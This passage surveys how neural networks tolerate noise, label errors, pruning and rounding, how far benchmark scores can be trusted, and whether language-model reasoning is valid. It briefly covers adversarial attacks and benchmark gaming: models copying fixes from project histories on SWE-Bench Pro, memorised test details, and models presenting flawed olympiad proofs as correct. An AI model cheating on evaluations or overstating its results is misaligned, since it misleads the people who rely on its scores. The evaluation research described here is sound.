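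An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in this way to cause an error. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such examples in image networks in 2013, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave roughly the explanation above in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In their best-known case, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to see. Training on adversarial examples makes a network harder to fool, but others usually still work. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a particular answer.

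Neural networks tolerate ordinary noise to a limited extent. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, added 15 kinds of corruption, including static, blur and artificial snow, to a standard set of photographs. A widely used network that classifies about 76% of the clean photographs correctly averages about 40% on the corrupted versions. Accuracy falls gradually as the corruption becomes more severe, and 40% is still far above chance with 1,000 categories. Later networks do better, but people can still recognise many of the pictures they get wrong.

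### Wrong labels in training

Random errors in the labels can also cancel out. Suppose "yes" is the right answer for a share q of patients with the same entries, and each label has a chance e of being flipped. The share of "yes" labels is then q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, which differs from one half by (1 − 2e)(q − ½). If e is below one half, the difference has the same sign as q − ½, so the more common label is still the right answer for most of these patients. For q = 0.9 and e = 0.3, the share of "yes" labels is 66%. The errors shrink the majority, so the network needs more examples to find it reliably.

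In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 random labels for every correct one. The networks still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. A random label is correct one time in ten, so out of 101 labels the right digit has about 11 and each wrong digit about 10. With enough examples, that small lead is sufficient for a network to learn the right digit.

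A large network can also memorise errors in its training labels. In another 2017 paper, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with entirely random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce the labels almost perfectly, even though there was no pattern in them to generalise from. Tolerance of bad labels therefore depends on the amount of data and the training method as well as the network.

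Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If doctors withhold penicillin from patients with mistaken allergy records, nearly every such patient has the label "no" for penicillin. A network trained on these cases will learn to output "no", and more data of the same kind will only strengthen the pattern. The test set contains the same mistake, so the network will still score well.

### Damage

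Early connectionists were especially interested in damage, because brains keep working when they lose some cells. One of their main arguments for networks was graceful degradation, meaning that performance falls gradually as damage increases. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, described NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech. Its performance fell slowly as they damaged its connections, and they concluded that no single link or unit was essential.

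In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) damaged a network that linked written words to their meanings and compared its errors with those of people who have deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. *Deep Dyslexia*, a follow-up by Plaut and Shallice (1993), gives the example of a patient who reads "river" as "ocean". The damaged network also sometimes settled on a word that had a similar meaning but looked quite different. After severe damage, it could no longer produce the exact meaning, but its output could still be good enough to choose between categories. Damage to almost any part of the network led to the same pattern of errors. This supports graceful degradation in a richer sense than a slowly falling score, since the wrong answers were often close to the right ones.

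Modern language models can likewise tolerate the loss of many of their weights, which developers remove, or "prune", to save memory and computing time. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which researchers removed 30% to 50% of a model's weights without retraining it. Performance collapsed beyond a certain threshold. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports that pruning models by 30% to 50% did little harm when they were then trained for a new task, representing the meaning of texts, but that performance fell sharply as the models shrank towards a billion parameters. This second result is weaker evidence of tolerance, because the later training could have repaired some of the damage.

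### A few critical weights

In all these pruning studies, it matters which weights are removed. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, to zero. For comparison, they kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest others. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better.

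| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| One critical weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 |

One model produced gibberish after losing a single weight. Yu and colleagues call such weights super weights, and most of the models they examined had no more than three. They found these weights by looking for a spike in the values that enter and leave a particular part of a layer, which requires running the model on just one prompt.

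The super weight multiplies an already large value to produce an enormous one. Connections that skip over layers then carry this value through the rest of the model. One effect is to make common words such as "the" less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. When the researchers removed the weight but restored the enormous value by hand, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also have other effects.

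Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in all five models for which they used Yu's locations. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test compares the model's perplexity for four fixed answers, and a model can rank these fairly well even when it can no longer write a sentence. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights had no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but they chose these weights by size alone. Yu's critical weight was not the largest in its model, so the five models may have super weights that this search missed.

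Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for critical units instead of single weights. They added noise to a model's input, ranked the units by how much their outputs changed, and switched units off in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 units. Three large models then scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Random guessing would have scored above zero on the multiple-choice benchmarks, so the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

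Llama-3.2-1B tolerated the loss of up to three of its four critical units but collapsed when it lost all four. Its normal perplexity is about 18. Switching off any three of the units raised it to at most 25, but switching off all four raised it to about 1.6 million. A researcher who tested units one at a time would therefore have concluded that the model was robust.

When Qin and colleagues switched off up to 1,000 random units in models of about 70 billion parameters, perplexity rose gradually. This is consistent with the other result, because only 3 of the largest model's more than 1.1 billion units are critical, and the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen units include all 3 is less than one in a billion billion. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could learn how NETtalk would respond to typical damage by damaging it at random, but in a model with a billion units this method reveals almost nothing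 about the worst case.

Large models often divide their layers into "experts", subnetworks of which only a few process each word. A model divided this way can still depend heavily on a handful of experts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed 10 particular experts out of 15,677 from DeepSeek-R1, and its mean score on five reasoning tests fell from 75.64 to 1.81. Removing random experts left it at 75.53. Removing 3 of 6,144 experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B did less harm, lowering its mean score on nine tasks from 70.22 to 55.00.

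Single weights seem to matter less in models of this type. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) set suspected super weights to zero in several of them, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. Its three critical weights were inside the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Wesel suspects that the way its developers balanced work between experts encouraged this dependence, but he did not test the idea. His accuracy check used only 570 questions, and he found that using different prompts could change which weights he suspected.

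### Rounding the weights

Computers usually store each of a model's weights in 16 binary digits (bits). Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits introduces a slight error in almost every one. These errors are small and mostly unrelated, so one would expect a network to tolerate them. Networks clearly tolerate rounding down to 16 bits. When Qin and colleagues ran a small Qwen model at 64, 32 and 16 bits, its perplexity stayed between 18.160 and 18.164.

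With fewer bits, unusually large values become a problem. Four bits allow 16 different values. If all weights are between −1 and 1, the allowed values can be 0.13 apart, and rounding moves no weight by more than 0.07. If one weight is 20, the same 16 values have to cover the range from −1 to 20, with gaps of 1.4. Every ordinary weight then becomes either −1 or 0.4. Clipping the outlier would protect the other weights, but if the outlier is a super weight, clipping it makes the model collapse. Yu and colleagues clip the outliers, round everything, and then restore the super weight's exact value. They report that this makes simple rounding work for much larger blocks of weights than before.

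Other forms of compression make errors that are harder to repair. *Low-rank* compression replaces a large table of weights with the product of two narrower tables, whose width is the rank. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) found that restoring the super weight alone in Llama 2 7B took a rank of at least 1,500. At that rank, the two narrower tables together hold about half as many numbers as the original. Recovering the full set of critical weights took a rank close to that of the original table, which saves no space. However, a layer without a super weight gave much the same result, so super weights do not fully explain the difficulty.

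### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Networks tolerate errors best when the errors are small, numerous and unrelated, as with mild static, random mislabelling and moderate rounding. Random damage is usually harmless because it rarely hits the few parts that matter. Neither safeguard applies when an attacker chooses which pixels to change, when the doctors labelling the data all make the same mistake, or when someone switches off four particular units. Given conflicting evidence, a network will almost always produce an answer, but the answer is sensible only if the weights are suitable. An engineer can measure how well a network copes with random faults by damaging it at random. To find out what an adversary could do, she has to search for the worst case, and failing to find a serious weakness doesn't prove that none exists.

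## What a performance score establishes

A test set, like random damage, shows how a network usually performs, not its worst case. A score supports a claim about how often the system will be wrong on cases like those tested. Statistics makes this claim exact under a few assumptions, which real tests often violate.

### From a test set to an error rate

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its network gives the wrong answer about amoxicillin. The expected error, R, is the probability that the network is wrong about a patient drawn at random from all those the hospital will use it on. Some of them are future patients, so nobody can measure R directly. The test-set error, R̂, is the share of wrong answers among n patients for whom the developers have the right answer. If the network is wrong about 200 of 10,000 such patients, R̂ is 2%.

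Random sampling links the two. If the test patients are independent random draws from the same population, R̂ is correct on average and seldom far off. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the chance of R̂ missing R by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

For 10,000 patients, this comes to 5% when ε is about 0.014. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that R is within 1.4 percentage points of 2%, meaning that at least 95% of test sets drawn this way would give a range containing R. The inequality holds however the network works, but methods that use the fact that errors are rare would narrow the range to roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. Hoeffding's margin is much wider for small test sets, at 6.1 points for 500 items and 21 points for 43.

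A system with a perfect test score can still fail. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and smaller for any higher rate. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a rate below about 0.1%. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

These figures assume that the developers chose one network before they saw the test results. If they test 100 versions and report the best, its score will partly reflect luck. A margin that covers all 100 scores at once is 2.0 points for a test of 10,000 items and 9.1 points for one of 500. Even this wider margin fails if they keep adjusting the network after seeing each score, because the network gradually comes to fit the test.

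### What the rate means for Ann

Suppose 9,000 of the test patients have no allergy on record, and the network gets 90 of them wrong. It gets 110 of the other 1,000 wrong. The overall error is still 2%, but it is 1% in the first group and 11% in the second. Ann belongs to the second group, so a doctor who tells her that the network is 98% reliable is overstating its reliability for patients like her.

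Ann also belongs to narrower groups, such as women of her age with a recorded allergy and kidney disease. A narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer test patients. Hoeffding's margin is 4.3 points for the 1,000 patients with an allergy on record and 43 points for a group of ten. No group is the obviously correct one, and for Ann herself the answer is simply right or wrong. (Adams's bound does apply to a single conclusion, but somebody has to supply the probabilities of its premises.)

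### When the cases change

The error rate can change even if the network doesn't. If the hospital opens an allergy clinic and half its patients then have an allergy on record, the expected error rises from 2% to 6%, the average of the 1% rate for patients without an allergy on record and the 11% rate for those with one. The 2% was correct for the old mix of patients. If allergic patients also move from ward 7 to ward 6, a network that relies on the ward will do worse within each group.

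In *Making AI Meaningful Again*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) consider this a general limitation of learned models, which need a stable environment and give no warning when their input no longer resembles the training data. They gave Google Translate a German sentence about a soldier called Mehl, which is also the German word for flour. The translation was "We have ordered flour to run", because the training data had too few examples of officers using surnames alone. Spam filters need frequent retraining for a similar reason.

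Landgrebe and Smith concede that deterministic AI systems do not generalise either, but claim that they at least report their failures. This is true of a program that stops when no rule applies, but Ann's rule base gives no warning when her allergy record is wrong. Developers can also give a network a check for unusual inputs, although this check will have its own error rate.

### Wrong answers in the key

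Hoeffding's inequality concerns how often the network disagrees with the labels, which is not the same as how often it is mistaken if some labels are wrong. Even careful experts get labels wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark, or shared test set, of difficult mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

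According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, errors affected 147 of the benchmark's original 350 problems, or 42%. The June 2026 version fixed 135 of these and removed 12. In the hardest tier, errors affected 19 of 50 problems, and that tier now has 43 problems.

Where the official answer was wrong, the benchmark marked correct solutions as failures, so a system that solved every problem would have scored below 100%. Such errors lower scores without favouring any model, so correcting them should raise scores and leave the ranking mostly unchanged. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports this result. But if a network has learned the same mistakes that the labels contain, its score is too high, just as doctors who trust false allergy records would score too high if checked against those records.

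### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and filtered out the faulty ones.

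Many faults remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function called "get_annotation" that wasn't named in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had repaired three at once and the tests checked all three.

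The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so most of their remaining failures may have been due to faulty problems. But the audit covered only problems that a model tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests that accept an incorrect fix.

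Some models already knew details of the test tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that this parameter had been added to the software in version 4.1 or 4.2, which it could have learned from the release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies to find out what they remembered. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the original fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. With such leakage, one of the two error rates no longer reliably predicts the other, because a model can do better on problems it has seen than on new ones of the same kind.

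OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

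The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of every task, estimates that 15% to 24% were unsolvable as written. If 24% were unsolvable, a model that didn't cheat could score at most 76%.

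### Two scores on the same day

A score can have a correct key and no leakage and still measure something other than what its name suggests. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score takes into account how many moves this requires. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the same model on the same private games:

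| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed for this purpose. Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with its reasoning retained, while no leading model on the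 official leaderboard had got past the first.

Both scores are valid, but the standard score is suited to comparing models on equal terms, while the adapter score is the better guide for someone who will use Astra with those features. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, did this when they compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8%. Astra's standard score is 62.7%, still a large improvement.

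The name may also overstate what the score shows, since AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize does not claim Astra has. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation acknowledges that they lack the complexity of the real world. The margin of error covers only further games of the same kind, so it does not indicate how well Astra would perform on other tasks.

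A metric can be misleading too. BLEU scores a machine translation by how closely its wording matches reference translations. Landgrebe and Smith cite scores of 28.4 for English to German and 41.8 for English to French as evidence of poor translation. But they also note that a sentence has several valid translations and that the reference set can't contain them all. A good translation can therefore score badly, which weakens their inference from the low scores.

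### Many steps in a row

A small error rate matters more when a task has many steps. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete the task 99% of the time, the system would need a success rate of 99.99% per step. In a derivation with sound rules, by contrast, true premises lead to a true conclusion after any number of steps.

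LeCun (2024), who helped develop modern neural networks, used this arithmetic against today's language models in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". A slide from his New York University seminar, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, adds the condition that errors are independent.

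Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that no error is recoverable. If the formula held, a model with an error rate of 1% per token would have an even chance of being wrong after about 70 tokens.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. If these key tokens have an error rate of 1% and all others 0.001%, a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 40% chance of containing no errors, compared with a 1 in 23,000 chance if every token had an error rate of 1%.

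But the problem returns in longer texts. If 9% of tokens are still key in a text of 10,000, the chance that the text is correct is about 1 in 9,300. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. But elsewhere they describe the proportion of key tokens as stable, which would make the chance of a correct text decay exponentially again. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark. They also cite the success of majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. This isn't strong evidence against LeCun, since voting can work even when errors compound. If 37% of attempts reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common.

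Recovery makes a bigger difference. Suppose a system goes off track with probability 1% at each step but, once off track, has a 20% chance per step of noticing and returning. In the long run it will be on track 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, of the time, however long the task is. Miranda suggests that a checker that rejects invalid steps could make this kind of recovery possible, but he reports no experiment. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies similar arithmetic to a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. If p is its present chance of being right, the chance after another round is

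p × (chance of keeping a right answer) + (1 − p) × (chance of repairing a wrong one).

If a model that is right 60% of the time keeps 95% of its right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones, one round of self-correction raises its accuracy to 69%, and further rounds bring it close to 86%. If it keeps only 80% and repairs 10%, one round lowers its accuracy to 52%, and it eventually falls to about 33%. So the reply that models correct themselves works only if they can recognise their errors without abandoning too many correct answers.

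Errors may also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which the failure rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where q is the rate without earlier mistakes and c measures their influence. With q = 0.1% and c = 0.02, the rate at step 100 would be 0.7%. The paper offers the model as an intuition and does not estimate c from data.

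The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's output with a reference text, using a measure of distance under which later tokens can't undo an earlier error. That measure is reasonable for a legal document, which must be correct throughout. But if a model first writes that a sum is 37 and then corrects it to 38, a user who only needs the final answer loses nothing. LeCun's formula may therefore be right about how often a whole text is free of errors but wrong about how often its final answer is correct.

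### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. They timed human experts on tasks that mostly involved software, then fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

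If a model had the same risk of fatal error in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (log 0.8/log 0.5). The philosopher Toby Ord made this comparison in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this ratio gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, not far from the measured 15. On the same assumption, its 99% horizon would be under one minute.

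METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, match a constant risk of failure less closely. They put the model's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, whereas a constant risk would predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. This suggests that the model failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. But the estimates are rough, and METR's 95% range for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

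A horizon measures how long tasks take people, and METR warns against reading it as the time a model can work unsupervised. A model may finish much faster. Most of the tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. The people METR timed often didn't know the software project, and on a sample of real tasks they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's regular programmers. METR prefers the 50% horizon because it changes less when somebody adds or removes a few tasks. A 99% horizon would be more relevant to someone who needs a task done correctly nearly every time, but it is harder to measure. It would take many more tasks and almost no faulty ones, since a model can't reach 99% on a set in which 2% of the tasks are impossible.

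### Scoring the Logic Theorist and MYCIN

Symbolic programs need performance scores too, because a sound program can still fail to find a proof. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, a success rate of 73% (Chauvet, 2018, *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*). Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in 1957 that most of its failures were due to running out of time or memory.

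This score differs from a network's error rate because anyone can check each of the 38 proofs line by line, and a correct proof stays correct however the program did on the other theorems. The 73% measures how often the program's search found a proof. It is weak evidence of how the program would do on other theorems, since the 52 were the opening ones of a single chapter and not a random sample.

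MYCIN, which advised on treating infections, had no such check on its individual answers. Victor Yu and colleagues' *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979) therefore compared it with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. For each case, the researchers collected MYCIN's recommendation, the treatment the patient had actually received, and recommendations from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions wrote down what they would prescribe, then judged the ten prescriptions for each case without knowing that a computer had produced one of them.

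The experts rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their 80 judgements, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable infection. The experts didn't know which prescriptions came from a computer. This mattered because they might otherwise have held them to a different standard.

The study shows that MYCIN's advice was of roughly specialist quality on these cases, but not that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, who was only two judgements behind. Hoeffding's margin would be 15 points even if the 80 judgements were independent, and they aren't, because they concern the same ten patients. The ground truth was also uncertain. The experts evidently disagreed about good treatment, since a leading specialist's prescriptions were rated acceptable only 62.5% of the time, and the study did not test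 whether patients would have recovered. MYCIN's rules could be read and debated, but the hospital would still have needed an evaluation like this one to know how good the advice was.

### Reliability without explanation

Some philosophers think that measured reliability can justify trust in a system nobody understands. They build on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Most people don't know how their eyesight works, for example, but trust it because it is usually right.

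Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended it to medical AI. On their view, a test score is only part of the evidence. It also matters whether the developers checked the software, whether the results hold when the assumptions change slightly, how well the method has performed in the past, and how experts judge it.

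In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) argues from medical practice that a treatment with good test results is preferable to one with a convincing explanation, because medical theories have often been wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London would limit each AI system to the tasks it has been tested on.

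The comparison with drugs is persuasive, but most benchmarks don't meet the standard it sets. Drug trials give some patients the drug and compare their outcomes with those of other patients. Testing a network on a typical benchmark only compares its outputs with stored labels, so Ann's network could match past prescriptions well without helping any patients.

An older objection to reliabilism also applies to performance scores. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) argues that any belief comes from a process that can be described more or less broadly, and that each description may have a different reliability. Ann's answer came from a network with an error rate of 2% overall and 11% for patients with a recorded allergy. Reliabilism alone doesn't determine which rate to use in judging whether her doctor's trust is justified. The hospital can report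 the rate for every group that is large enough to measure and plausibly relevant, but somebody has to decide which groups those are.

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Andrew Smart and colleagues (2020) argue on moral grounds that when a decision seriously affects someone, the people who deploy the system owe a justification that reliability can't provide. They also argue that the system needs human procedures around it. A patient who is refused a drug may reasonably want to know why, and to have someone reconsider, even if the refusals are right 98% of the time. A reliabilist can accept this, because it concerns what the hospital owes the patient, not whether the system's answer is likely to be true.

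The ward network is a harder problem because it concerns reliability itself. A reliabilist can correctly say that its high score on patients from the same hospital never justified using it elsewhere, but the hospital would have to know that ward numbers matter before it thought to test patients who had moved. Someone who had looked at the weights and found −5 on "the patient is on ward 7" would know at once which test to run.

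## Right answers and valid reasoning in language models

In *Connectionism and the Mind* (1991), William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen described a small network that judged arguments in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each input encoded two premises and a conclusion, such as "if A, then B; A; therefore B". The network had to identify the argument's form and whether it was valid. Some invalid arguments closely resembled valid ones. For example, "if A, then B; B; therefore A" contains the same three sentences, but it is invalid because when A is false and B is true, its premises are true and its conclusion is false.

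Bechtel and Abrahamsen trained the network by backpropagation on labelled arguments, then tested it on arguments it had not seen. It got most of these right, well above chance, but made some mistakes. They took this as evidence that logical skill is partly pattern recognition. The network gave only a verdict on each argument, without a derivation that anyone could check.

### Verdicts, steps and rules

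Language models can write out their reasoning, so a reader can examine it as well as the answer. Suppose a model reads the three entries about Ann and answers that she must not have amoxicillin. The answer is right even if the model's explanation is that Ann is on ward 7, where patients seldom get amoxicillin. If the model instead writes out the eight-line derivation given earlier, its steps are valid, because each line follows from the ones before. A theorem prover would write the same lines by following rules that guarantee each step is valid for any patient. The language model may write them without following any such rule, and then write an invalid line for Ben.

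The three achievements need different evidence. An answer key is enough to score verdicts. To score steps, somebody has to read the solution, and even a thousand valid solutions don't guarantee that the next one will be valid. Showing that a system follows a rule that guarantees valid steps requires a proof about the process that writes them.

### Right constants without proofs

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) scored answers and reasoning steps separately on the same problems. Their test, IneqMath, has 200 new problems written by medallists of International Mathematical Olympiad standard. In about half, the task is to find the best constant in an inequality, and in the rest it is to find the correct sign between two expressions.

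A much easier problem shows how an answer can be right without a proof. The task is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C can't exceed 2. The answer is 2, but one trial doesn't show that the inequality holds for all other values when C = 2. The proof is that a + b − 2√(ab) equals (√a − √b)², which is never negative. Testing only a = b = 1 gives the wrong answer on a similar problem, √a + √b ≥ C√(a + b), where it suggests that C is √2, or about 1.41. If a stays at 1 and b shrinks towards 0, both √a + √b and √(a + b) approach 1, so C can't exceed 1, which is the correct answer.

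Five automated judges, each a language model with its own instructions, assessed every solution. One compared the final answer with the key. The others checked for general claims based only on examples, missing justifications, rounded numbers where the proof needed exact ones, and arithmetic slips. A solution passed only if all five judges accepted it.

| Model | Right final answer | Right answer and no flaw found |
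|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Mean across models | 43.0% | 5.0% |

Grok 3 mini gave the most right answers, but more than three times as many of o3's solutions passed every judge. On average, 85% of a model's solutions lacked a justification somewhere and 59.7% generalised from examples, while only 6.8% contained an arithmetic error.

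The right-hand column may understate how many solutions were valid. Three of the step judges agreed with human annotators at least 91% of the time, but the arithmetic judge agreed only 71% of the time. Mistakes also accumulate when a solution has to satisfy several judges. If each of the four step judges independently accepted 95% of flawless solutions, only 81% of those solutions would pass all four. A step can also follow from earlier ones even if the model doesn't explain why.

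Reasoning models were also limited to 10,000 tokens of output by default. Under that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7% of the final answers right, presumably because it often ran out of tokens. In a separate experiment on 40 of the problems, 43% of its solutions passed every judge. Asking it to criticise and revise its own work raised this to 48%, a gain of only two problems. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31%, but o1 stayed at 8% whether it could write 5,000 tokens or 40,000.

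### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

Human graders are slower than automated judges but more reliable. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four experts with olympiad experience marked each proof out of 7, with two graders assigned to each problem.

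The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 19% and 25%. The other seven models scored below 5% and together produced one perfect proof in 168 attempts. Yet leading models already matched top human contestants in competitions that asked only for a number.

Flawed logic was the most common fault. o3-mini often labeled a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it. Models also extended patterns from small cases without proof, as in IneqMath. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as correct. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3's output stated that it had no rigorous solution.

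The steps can also be better than the final answer. One problem was to find all positive integers that satisfy a certain condition. The model QwQ correctly deduced that every even number does, but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards one boxed answer, which can lead a model to look for a single answer in every problem.

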